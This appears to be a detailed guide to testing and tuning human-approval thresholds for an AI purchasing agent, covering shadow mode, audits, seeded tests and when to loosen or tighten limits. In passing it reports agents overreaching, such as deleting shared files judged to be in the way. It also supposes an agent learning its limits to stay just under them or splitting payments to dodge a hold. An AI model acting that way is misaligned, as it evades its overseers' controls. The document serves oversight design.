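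The advertising standard AdCP has modes called audit, advisory and enforce, which suit the last three steps. As Rijo notes, the modes let an organization see what its thresholds would block before it enforces them. AdCP can record the mode with each check, so a manager can tell from the log whether a purchase that the governance agent denied still went ahead, as in advisory mode, or was stopped, as in enforce mode. Without that record, the manager could count advisory denials as purchases the rules had stopped.

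Other software has had similar settings for some time. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization V1 API*, which helps control which software runs on a company's servers, offers one mode that blocks and logs and another that only logs. AI Agent Assembly's *Type Alias* describes an "observe" mode for AI agents that lets every action through and records what would have happened otherwise.

A company should test each mode before relying on it, because a mode may not do what its name suggests. According to *PermissionsMode*, a documentation page for an open-source tool, the tool's advertised advisory mode kept denying and holding actions until this was fixed in version 0.7.0. The opposite fault, an enforce mode that only logs actions, would be more dangerous because there would be no delays to alert anyone to it.

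### Replaying past payments

Replaying past records takes little effort and lets a company compare many versions of its rules. A year of the invented wholesaler's records would contain 104,000 payments, about 520 of them wrong.

When it replays past payments, the software has to use only the facts that were available when each payment went out. If it checks last year's payments against today's supplier list, almost every payee looks known, and the new-payee limit rarely triggers. Bank details, running totals and the history behind a deviation trigger also have to be as they were at the time. A company that overwrites old supplier records may not be able to replay some of its rules.

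The company can also easily fit the rules too closely to past mistakes. If it adjusts a cut-off until it catches most of last year's errors, that cut-off may work less well on new ones. The company should choose its cut-offs using, for example, the first nine months of records, and then test them once on the last three.

Replay is most reliable for estimating workload. It shows how often each trigger fires and how often two fire on the same payment. The company should look at the busiest days as well as the average, since approvers who can manage 55 requests on an ordinary day may get twice that at the end of a month.

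A small file of known cases is useful alongside the full replay. AdCP has a tool that tests rules for advertising content against samples, each with the result the advertiser expects. For example, a car maker might expect its rules to block a story about a crash. The invented wholesaler's file could include the $9,400 invoice for a $940 order of paper and some unusual payments that were correct. The firm would test its rules against these cases whenever it changed a rule.

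### Running on live payments

Running the rules in shadow mode mainly tests whether the live data is complete. In a replay, every record is complete, but a live payment may arrive before someone has entered the delivery or while a price feed is down. After a few weeks, the company should replay the same payments from its records and compare the two sets of results. If the replay holds a payment that the live rules passed, the live software was probably missing data at the time.

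Approvers shouldn't see the results yet. If they know that a rule flagged a payment, they may refuse it for that reason, and the company can no longer compare the rule with an independent decision.

The test should cover at least one month end, and the company should wait before it counts the errors. A supplier may take weeks to ask about a missing payment, so an error count for last week's payments is nearly always too low.

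Once the company turns on warnings, people can point out problems that the log doesn't show, such as a reason nobody understands or a request that reaches the wrong manager. This step should be short because nobody has to act on these warnings, so people may get used to dismissing them, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 at once.

The warnings should also go to people, not to the agent. AdCP allows a governance agent to attach notes to a purchase it approves, for example that the budget is close to its limit. A buying agent that receives such notes can learn the limits and keep its orders just below them.

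### Testing the agent's own proposals

The term "shadow mode" can also refer to a test of the agent rather than of its approval thresholds. Agentic AI's *Governance Best Practices*, an online guide, recommends this test when a company first introduces an agent and again after the agent's capabilities change.

In a shadow-mode test, employees keep buying and paying as before while the software applies the rules to their payments. But an agent might place more small orders than employees do, use more new suppliers or repeat one mistake across a batch, so the same rules could hold far more or far fewer of its payments.

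In shadow mode, the agent proposes purchases and payments that nobody carries out, and the company compares them with what its employees did. A difference isn't always the agent's mistake. The agent may have found a better price, or the employee may have known that the supplier was about to close for a month. Someone should judge a sample of the differences without knowing which choice was the agent's.

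This comparison works best one decision at a time. If the agent would have ordered 40 boxes of paper on Monday but the employee ordered none, the agent's proposal on Tuesday starts from a stock level that its order would have changed. The comparison becomes less meaningful the longer the test runs without resetting the agent to the real situation.

A company that is about to let an agent handle purchasing should combine the tests by applying the thresholds to the payments the agent proposes while employees still do the purchasing. These are the kind of payments it will eventually use the thresholds to sort.

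### Why past approvals are poor labels

To count misses and false alarms, the company needs to label each payment as right or wrong. The records already show which payments people approved and refused, but those decisions may not be reliable labels.

At the invented wholesaler, approvers refuse 4 of the 8 wrong payments held each week and approve the other 4. If the firm treats every approval as proof that a payment was correct, a rule that flags all 8 scores 4 catches and 4 false alarms. A rule that flags only the 4 obvious mistakes would score better. A company that trains a model on past approvals has the same problem, because the model learns to let through the kinds of mistakes that approvers missed.

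Refusals are unreliable too. A manager may refuse a correct payment because the department's budget has run out or because they prefer another supplier.

Better labels come from what happened afterwards, such as a refund, a duplicate invoice or a supplier's statement that doesn't match the company's records. Two people can also separately review the evidence for a sample of payments, without seeing the original decisions.

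A second bias, which is harder to notice, is that the company mostly learns the outcome of payments that somebody reviewed. Suppose the invented wholesaler has been holding 277 payments a week and counts only the errors that its approvers caught. Those errors were all in held payments, so the current thresholds seem to flag 100% of wrong payments when they actually flag 80%. Any new rule that holds different payments will appear to add only false alarms, because nobody has checked those payments for errors.

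The only dependable remedy is to check a random sample of the payments that the thresholds would let through. If the firm checks 10% of them, each error it finds represents about ten in the full set. But with only 2 wrong payments among the 1,723 that pass each week, it will find none in most weeks, so a few weeks without errors are weak evidence that the thresholds work.

### How many clean checks are enough

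Suppose the invented wholesaler wants to show that fewer than 0.2% of the payments its thresholds let through are wrong. It checks n of them at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If p were above the bound, a clean run would be less than 5% likely. To lower the bound to 0.2%, the firm needs 3 ÷ 0.002, or 1,500, clean checks. Checking 10% of the 1,723 payments that pass each week gives about 172 checks, so the test takes about nine weeks.

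The firm would probably fail this test even though its thresholds are good enough. The true error rate is 2 in 1,723, or about 0.12%, so 1,500 checks would find 1.7 errors on average. The chance of finding none is about 17%.

A larger sample can allow for a few errors and still show that the rate is below 0.2%.

| Errors the invented wholesaler allows | Checks needed | Chance of passing at the true rate | Weeks at 10% a week |
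|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 17% | 9 |
| 2 | 3,150 | 29% | 18 |
| 5 | 5,260 | 43% | 31 |
| 10 | 8,480 | 60% | 49 |
| 20 | 14,530 | 81% | 84 |

To have a good chance of passing, the firm would have to make 14,530 checks, which would take more than a year and a half if it checked 10% of the payments, or more than eight weeks if it checked all of them. At $6 of an approver's time per check, this would cost about $87,000. The firm could instead aim to show that the error rate is below 0.5%, which would take about 1,260 checks with no more than two errors. If it checked 10% of the payments, it would finish in a little over seven weeks and have an 82% chance of passing. However, 0.5% is the error rate for all of its payments, so passing would show only that the payments the thresholds release have a lower error rate than a random selection.

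Before it starts, the firm has to fix the sample size and the number of errors it will allow. If it restarts the count after every error, it will eventually get 1,500 clean checks in a row, even if its thresholds are poor.

The formula assumes that checks find every error. If checkers find only half of the errors, the bound doubles, and 1,500 clean checks show only that the rate is below 0.4%. These checks therefore have to be more thorough than an ordinary approval. The formula also treats payments as independent, but one misread price list can cause errors in forty payments at once. A sample from a period without such a batch is weak evidence about the risk of one.

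A low overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group of payments. The new-payee limit holds 90 of the 100 weekly payments to new payees, so at most 10 pass. A 10% sample would include about one of these a week, and nine checks without an error after nine weeks would be compatible with an error rate as high as 28%. The firm should check all 10 each week. If it found no errors in the same nine weeks, the highest compatible error rate would fall to about 3%.

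### Anthropic's tests of its automated checker

Anthropic tested Claude Code's automated checker on real actions before the study in which it blocked 89% of planted commands. The checker's first stage quickly decides whether to block an action and leans toward blocking. A second, slower stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

| Stages used | Correct actions blocked, of 10,000 real actions | Misses, of 52 real overreaches | Misses, of 1,000 invented data thefts |
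|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overreach here is a dangerous action that goes beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting shared files that the agent judged to be in the way. The false-alarm rate is known more precisely than the miss rate. With 10,000 actions, the true false-alarm rate is very likely between 0.3% and 0.5%. With only 52 overreaches, the measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Most companies will also have far fewer wrong actions than correct ones to test on. If the invented wholesaler learned only of the 4 wrong payments its approvers catch each week, it would need 13 weeks to collect 52 examples.

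The 52 overreaches also have the bias described above. They came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overreaches that nobody noticed are missing. If those are harder for the checker to detect, it probably misses more than 17% of all overreaches.

The invented data thefts were caught more often than the real cases. This may be partly because sending secrets to a stranger is easier to recognize than an overeager cleanup. Even so, a company that tests its thresholds only on invented cases should expect to miss real ones more often.

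In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one kind of miss, the user had approved a similar action earlier. A purchasing checker could likewise treat a manager's approval of one renewal as covering a different supplier. A company can therefore learn more about what to fix from reading individual misses than from the miss rate.

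The second stage reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose a checker had the same rates on the invented wholesaler's payments, which nobody has tested. The first stage alone would hold about 169 correct payments a week, compared with 8 for both stages, and would flag about one more wrong payment. The extra holds would cost about $1,610 a week. Since approvers catch half of the wrong payments and each catch saves 60% of the amount, the first stage alone would be worth using only if the average wrong payment exceeded about $5,200.

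### What shadow mode can't show

Shadow mode tests the rules but not the people who will answer the requests. It doesn't actually hold payments, so nobody has to decide on them, and the test can't measure what share of bad payments approvers would catch. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which shadow mode would not have revealed. Even if approvers answer practice requests, they know that a wrong answer has no consequences.

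A shadow test can't show how people and agents will respond once a limit starts to delay them. For example, they may split orders or attach an urgent purchase to an old approval. After enforcement begins, the company should look for a new cluster of payments just under each limit.

Shadow mode also doesn't show what would have happened if the company had acted differently. If a threshold would have held an urgent order, the log doesn't show whether the supplier would have waited or sold the goods to someone else. When people refuse a payment during the test, nobody finds out whether it would have caused a loss.

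Shadow mode doesn't hold any actions, so later events can differ from what would happen under enforcement. If the invented wholesaler's agent splits a $20,000 purchase into four payments of $5,000, a seven-day limit on payments to each supplier flags the second, third and fourth, but in shadow mode all four go out. Under enforcement, an approver might approve or reject the whole series when the software held the second payment, so the shadow log would show three requests where approvers would have had one.

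A limited release can fill some of these gaps. The company could enforce the thresholds for a random half of its suppliers and keep the old controls for the rest, then compare delays, unanswered requests and order sizes. It should assign suppliers to the groups rather than individual payments, so that a purchase split into several payments stays in one group. Errors are too rare for this comparison to show much about the ones the thresholds miss.

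### Small first releases

Fabric's marketing product moves from simulated to live sending in stages. Canvass' *Campaign pass workflow* describes dry runs in which people must approve each message but the software only simulates sending it. Switching to live sending is a separate decision that requires further checks. According to Fabric, an administrator can also let software approve messages for a low-risk campaign, but for now only in dry runs and for at most 31 days. This option is off by default. The first live launch sends one message, and volume then grows from about 8 messages per inbox in the first week toward 30 from the fourth week.

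In purchasing, the closest equivalent is a low hard spending limit and a small balance in the agent's account, both of which rise as the evidence improves.

AdExchanger's *Why Your First AdCP Project Is Probably Going To Fail*, an opinion column, recommends starting with read-only access, then trying real purchases with one partner and a tiny budget. The pilot is meant to test the process, including purchases that wait hours or days for an answer, rather than to make money. The column adds human approval and an audit trail only before the company expands, which is too late for payments. Approval should be in place before the first real payment, because the pilot is also the best chance to see whether approvers can do the job.

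### Utah's prescribing pilot

Since October 2026, a pilot in Utah has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. The pilot started with strict human approval and relaxes it in stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every case after the system has issued the prescription |
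| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample |

Accounts of the details differ. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. The later reviews take place at least weekly in the second stage. In the third, they cover a 10% sample each month and every case involving a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician, with daily reviews followed by weekly samples.

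The first stage sets the threshold at zero, and the second is close to "run and notify", except that someone is guaranteed to read the notification. To advance, the system must meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

These targets are statistically modest. Finding no serious events among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and among 500 with up to 0.6%. If physicians judged one prescription for each of the first 100 patients, a system with a true agreement rate of 91% would still reach 95% agreement about one time in ten. Like any label based on human decisions, agreement can also mislead, because a physician who sees the system's recommendation first may simply accept it.

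The pilot relies more on limiting possible harm. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, offers no oral medication and doesn't cover severe acne. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state also weighs harm and reversibility when deciding whether to allow a test.

An older Utah pilot shows why each kind of decision should have its own count. Doctronic's system, which renews existing prescriptions, could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 within each medication group. If the original 250 had been split equally among ten groups, a clean record on the 25 in each group would have been compatible with an error rate of about 11%. With 250 in a group, the figure is about 1.2%. After that phase, physicians review a random sample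 of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The same pilot led to a dispute about when to stop it. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an article from another law firm, Hooper Lundy, reports that in April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The article also reports that the incidents had been rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" in a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions. Such ratings can settle whether to continue only if the people in charge have agreed beforehand how serious an incident has to be to stop the pilot.

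### When to move forward or back

A company should write down its criteria before it sees the results, and someone who doesn't benefit from a fast release should apply them. In Utah's pilots, companies can propose their own benchmarks, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the field must approve them. A pilot advances only when the evidence shows that it has met its benchmarks, not on a schedule. The agreements also avoid rewarding a company for sending fewer cases to a person. Similarly, a company shouldn't judge a purchasing agent by how few payments it holds, because that gives the purchasing team a reason to loosen the thresholds.

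For the invented wholesaler, the criteria might look like this:

| Invented wholesaler's step | Move forward when | Stop or move back when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The rules give the right result on every known case, and the busiest day is within the review budget | A rule needs facts that the old records don't contain |
| Silent running | The log covers a month end, and a replay of the same payments gives the same results | Live data are missing or late |
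| Warnings | Requests reach the right approvers, who can tell from each one what to check | People dismiss warnings without opening them |
| Enforcement for some suppliers | Approvers answer at least 92% of requests in time, and audits stay within the planned number of errors | The queue exceeds the review budget for two weeks, or a payment goes to a changed account without a hold |

Rolling back a threshold should increase human review. If the company switches a faulty threshold from enforce to advisory, the payments that threshold used to hold go straight through. It is safer to hold every payment in the affected group until someone fixes the rule. If that creates more requests than approvers can handle, the company should reduce what the agent may buy.

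One serious failure is enough reason to move back, but one ordinary error is not. Even if the invented wholesaler's thresholds work as planned, it will find an error in its 10% audit about every five weeks. If it moved back only after three errors in four weeks, it would have about a 5% chance of doing so in any given four weeks when nothing had changed. But if the number of wrong payments getting through tripled, that chance would rise to only about 43%. The firm therefore also needs faster signals, such as complaints from suppliers.

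A new model, a new payment system or a large change to the agent's instructions can make earlier test results outdated. The company should then return the affected thresholds to shadow mode and have people approve those payments in the meantime. Correcting the wording of a request doesn't require this, though it may change the catch rate.

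## Adjusting thresholds after launch

Thresholds that passed every test can stop working within months because the agent, the suppliers and the approvers all change, so a company has to keep measuring how its thresholds perform. The table lists six useful measures, with the values the invented wholesaler would see if everything went to plan.

| Measure | Invented wholesaler's plan | What it can show | What it can't show |
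|---|---|---|---|
| Share of payments held | 14% | A trigger that has stopped firing, or a growing queue | Whether the held payments are the risky ones |
| Refusal and edit rates | 1.4% of held payments refused | Whether approvers ever disagree with the agent | How many errors they miss |
| Time to decide | Within each approver's hour | Decisions too fast for the checks they need | Whether a slow approver was reading |
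| Share reaching the default on silence | 2.5% to 7.3% of held payments | Gaps in cover | Whether the people who answered were careful |
| Errors in the audit sample | 0.12% of payments that passed without review | Errors the triggers miss | Errors the approvers miss |
| Catch rate on seeded tests | 50% | Whether approvers notice the kinds of error tested | Whether they notice other kinds |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tracking a similar set of measures and setting a review budget for each reviewer. If requests exceed that budget, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

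The time taken to decide on a request can include hours when nobody was looking at it. Yu and colleagues found that the median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. The reviewers' comments became fewer and shorter over the same period, so the code probably spent the extra hours waiting in a queue. A company should therefore log when the approver opens a request as well as when it arrives. Very short times are more informative than long ones, because an approver who takes two seconds can't have compared an invoice with the order and delivery record.

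A change in the number of refusals is also ambiguous. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that the number of errors an institution sees equals the number of outputs, times the error rate, times the chance that a reviewer detects an error. If the invented wholesaler's approvers catch 2 wrong payments a week instead of the usual 4, the agent may be making half as many mistakes, or the approvers may be catching half their usual share.

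*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. This is a good rule if there are enough requests. A careful approver at the invented wholesaler has about a 48% chance of finding nothing wrong in 50 requests, but about a 2% chance in the 277 requests of a full week.

### What a 98% approval rate means

A 98% approval rate for held payments is normal if the agent's proposals are good, but it could also mean that the triggers hold the wrong payments or that approvers have stopped reading. Seeded tests and audits can distinguish between these explanations.

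| Reason for the 98% | Seeded tests | Audit of payments that passed without review | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposals are good | Approvers catch most errors | Few errors | Consider holding fewer payments |
| The triggers are poor | Approvers catch most errors | About as many errors per payment as in the queue, or more | Replace or adjust the triggers |
| The approvers are inattentive | Approvers miss most errors | Could be high or low | Repair the review |

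More than one of these can be true. The company should also recheck some of the payments that people approved, because neither the seeded tests nor the usual audit sample covers real errors that approvers let through.

Audits should also record how much money each error involves, because losses can change a lot while the number of errors stays the same. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) used several historical datasets to test rules for approving transactions automatically. Among the approved transactions in one card payment dataset, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions. In a cryptocurrency dataset, its share of the money was less than a twentieth of its share of the transactions.

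### Running seeded tests safely

A seeded test shows approvers a deliberately wrong request and records whether they catch it. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented errors, outputs already known to be bad, or replays of near misses. With an invented error, the tester already knows the right answer. With a replay, someone first has to take plenty of time to work out the right answer, then compare it with what approvers decide under their normal workload. Replays take more effort, but approvers are less likely to recognize them as tests.

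The payment service has to block a seeded payment even if someone approves it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test becomes an incident if its failure can change a live system. It recommends following an action through the whole approval process to check that a rejection blocks every path and that an edited action needs a new approval. The author's approval queue failed this audit. A company can first test the block with a small payment between two of its own accounts.

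If the test involves new bank details, a good approver will phone the supplier, so either the supplier should know about the test or the tester should be ready to stop the call. The software has to leave the seeded payment out of the agent's running totals and the supplier's history, or the test could trigger holds on real payments.

The tests should be spread over several weeks. If the invented wholesaler put 40 seeded errors into one week's queue, 15% of requests would be wrong instead of 3%, and approvers might become more alert than usual. At five a week, the same 40 tests would take eight weeks and raise the share of wrong requests to under 5%. Even five a week may improve the catch rate a little, which is a benefit as long as the tests continue.

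Approvers should know that tests happen, but not when, and should see the result soon after each one. If the company punishes approvers for failing tests, they may start refusing anything unusual, so the company should also count how often they refuse correct payments.

### Evidence that approval works in financial services

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed proposal for judging whether human approval is real. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Under the proposal, each agent a financial firm uses would have a standard profile that states, in testable terms, how independently the agent works, where it may work, what it may do and which controls contain it.

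The profile rates independence from T0, for an agent that can't act, to T4, for one that acts with no approval at the time. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A firm can't claim T2 just because its software has an approval step. Hsu and colleagues ask for the following evidence:

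- how long approvers take, and how often they edit or reject a proposal
- whether the request shows the specific resource affected and the consequence
- the quality of a sample of reviews
- the results of habituation tests, which are seeded tests with execution blocked

If the logs show that people consistently approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings. The firm then has to show that people can take over when the agent asks for help, how quickly they respond and what the agent does in the meantime. Reclassifying the agent stops the firm from relying on a control that isn't working, but it doesn't make the agent safer.

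An outside assessor can run the tests, but the firm has to supply this evidence because only its own approval logs record how its approvers behave in ordinary work.

Hsu and colleagues don't give a catch rate or decision time separating T2 from T3. They acknowledge that any such cut-offs need field testing, and that nobody yet knows whether habituation tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also call for labor protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. A company can adopt the list of evidence now but will have to choose its own cut-offs.

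### When the catch rate is 30%

Suppose the invented wholesaler runs 40 seeded tests and its approvers catch 12. The catch rate is 30%, not the 50% the firm assumed when it set its limits. In the break-even formula, this raises the limit for known payees from about $10,560 to about $17,600:

$10 ÷ (0.0032 × 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ $17,600

The calculation uses the unrounded error rate of 6 in 1,900. Holding a payment between the old limit and the new one now costs more than it saves. For example, reviewing a $14,000 payment costs $10 and prevents an average loss of about $8.

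Raising the limit would save that review time, but it wouldn't stop any more errors. Approvers would still miss 70% of the wrong payments they saw, and wrong payments between the two limits would go out without review. The firm would also save only a little money, less than $4 for each payment it released. Even if all 160 payments that its value limits hold each week were between the two limits, it would gain less than $640 a week.

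Improving the review could save much more. Of the 8 wrong payments in the queue each week, approvers catch 2.4 at a 30% catch rate and 4 at 50%. If the average wrong payment in the queue is $5,000, catching another 1.6 saves about $4,800 a week.

| Invented wholesaler's response | Wrong payments caught each week | Saving each week |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to $17,600 | 2.4 or fewer | Less than $640 |
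| Restore the catch rate to 50% | 4 | About $4,800, minus the cost of the repair |

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but the company can change it. At a catch rate of 10%, the limit for known payees would be about $52,800. If the company followed the formula and kept raising its limit as its reviews got worse, it would eventually review almost nothing. It should first try to improve its reviews, then test again, and raise the limit only if the catch rate stays low.

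The repair should start with the errors that approvers missed. If they caught 9 of 20 wrong amounts but only 3 of 20 wrong payees, for example, the request may need to show the payee's name next to the one on the order. If they missed all kinds of error equally, the cause is more likely workload or habit. Holding fewer payments can then be part of the repair, because *Oversight Has a Capacity* suggests that a less tired reviewer catches more errors.

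Some evidence suggests that review can improve by this much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised agents whose work contained a hidden defect, such as a program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants resolved the defect in 27.8% of cases in one round and 51.4% in the next. The two rounds included only 71 cases in total, and none involved approving payments. Some participants also missed the defect after running a check that exposed it, so giving approvers the right evidence won't be enough on its own.

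The invented wholesaler's 30% catch rate is uncertain too. With 12 catches in 40 tests, the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 45%, which puts the limit for known payees between about $11,700 and $29,300. The firm can be fairly sure that the rate is below 50%, because approvers who caught half of all errors would catch 12 or fewer of 40 less than 1% of the time. It therefore has enough evidence to start the repair, but not to choose $17,600 as the new limit. Running four times as many tests would roughly halve the range of plausible rates.

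### How thresholds drift

The right threshold can change when the model does. A new version may make fewer mistakes, which would justify a higher limit, or it may make new kinds of mistakes that no trigger covers. The company should record the model version with every payment so that it can compare error rates across versions.

More new suppliers mean more payments for people to review. If the invented wholesaler opened a branch and began paying 200 new payees a week instead of 100, its new-payee limit would hold about 180 payments a week for approval instead of 90. Some of these suppliers would soon count as known payees, and the error rate for known payees might rise because more of them would have short histories.

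Inflation makes a fixed limit stricter. If prices rise by 3% a year, a $10,560 limit will be worth about $9,100 in today's money after five years, so the software will hold more routine payments. The cost of holding a payment usually rises as well, so the company should recalculate the limit each year with current wages and delay costs.

Exceptions usually make the rules looser. A manager exempts one supplier after a complaint about a late payment, then another, and each exemption seems reasonable on its own. If every exception removed 2% of the remaining holds, 20 exceptions would remove about a third of them. The company should count all the payments released by exceptions and compare the total with the original plan, instead of judging each exception separately.

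According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a program to do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

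Claude Code's automatic mode suspends the broadest of these exceptions so that its checker can still examine the commands they cover, then restores them when the user changes mode. Purchasing software could similarly suspend all exceptions after an incident without losing the record of them.

### Earned trust or habit

More experienced users also give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

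Anthropic interprets this as users gradually trusting the agent more and changing how they supervise it. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's internal figures give this some support. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is reasonable to check an agent less if it makes fewer mistakes.

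The same figures could also reflect habit, because people who are tired of prompts can turn them off without any evidence that the agent has improved. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% were to add missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

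Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change may be users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Users who distrusted the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting ones in the data.

Both readings are probably true of some users, but the data can't show how many because they don't include the wrong actions that people let through. A company can learn more about its own approvers. If they approve more payments while their catch rate on seeded tests holds steady and audits find fewer errors, their trust is earned. If the catch rate falls, the rise in approvals is at least partly habit.

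Supervising an agent by interrupting it when needed doesn't suit payments, even if the agent has earned trust. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. A manager who interrupts a purchasing agent after it has sent the money can't stop that payment.

### Rules for changing a threshold

The people who want a threshold changed often have a reason to want it looser, since buyers want their orders sooner and approvers want a shorter queue. Both should be able to propose changes, but someone else, such as the financial controller, should decide whether to loosen a threshold.

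Tightening a threshold needs less protection than loosening one. A manager who suspects fraud can reasonably lower a limit at once and examine the evidence later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to software that learns from people's approvals. The software may narrow what an agent can do, or ask for further approval, but it can't widen the agent's authority. If a person consistently approves one kind of action, the software can propose a rule that allows it, and the person responsible decides whether to adopt the rule.

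This arrangement prevents the software from loosening its own rules. However, past approvals include errors that approvers missed, so the company should ask for audits and seeded tests before it accepts such a proposal.

For a proposal to loosen a threshold, the process could be:

1. Write down the new threshold, the reason for it and the result that would reverse it.
2. Run it in shadow mode while the old threshold stays in force, and thoroughly check the payments that only the old one holds.
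3. Have the controller approve it, with a date for the next review.
4. Save the old version, and record with each payment which version applied.
5. Audit more of the newly released payments than usual for the first few months.

The evidence also has to be recent. Deng proposes a method that automates approval only where random audits support it and sends everything else to people. It adds a margin for chance to the audited error rate, plus an allowance for any rise since the audits. In one example, 6,643 audits found 85 errors, and the margin for chance brought the estimated rate to 1.9%, just below the 2% limit. But the evidence was 15 days old on average. If the true rate could have risen by 0.05 percentage points a day, the estimate would be about 2.7%, and people would have to review those transactions again.

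More auditing gives fresher evidence but takes up reviewers' time. In the same set of online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of transactions when Deng's method audited 5% of them, 23.2% at an audit rate of 10%, and 37.6% at 30%. The lowest rate produced too little evidence to automate as many transactions, while at the highest rate most of the reviewing was auditing. Deng simulated the audits on past data, so a company would have to find its own best rate.

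After a serious incident, the company should return to stricter limits the same day for every payment that could have the same fault. Going back to an earlier version is quick, but the software should restore only the thresholds. If it also restored the old supplier list, it could bring back a fraudster's bank account or drop a recent sanctions match.

A change of model calls for the same caution. Hsu and colleagues list it among the changes that can void an agent's profile. In their example of a bank's payment agent, when the vendor releases a new version, the profile is suspended until the bank has finished retesting. If the vendor still offers the old version, a company can avoid a surge in reviews by keeping it in use while testing the new one in shadow mode.

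The main risk of tightening quickly and loosening slowly is that the thresholds only ever get stricter. Each incident adds a rule, the queue grows, and approvers catch a smaller share of the errors in it. An emergency limit should have a review date, such as 30 days after it takes effect. The controller must then either confirm the limit and find the approver time it needs, or test a looser replacement. The limit shouldn't lapse automatically, because an attacker could wait for that date.
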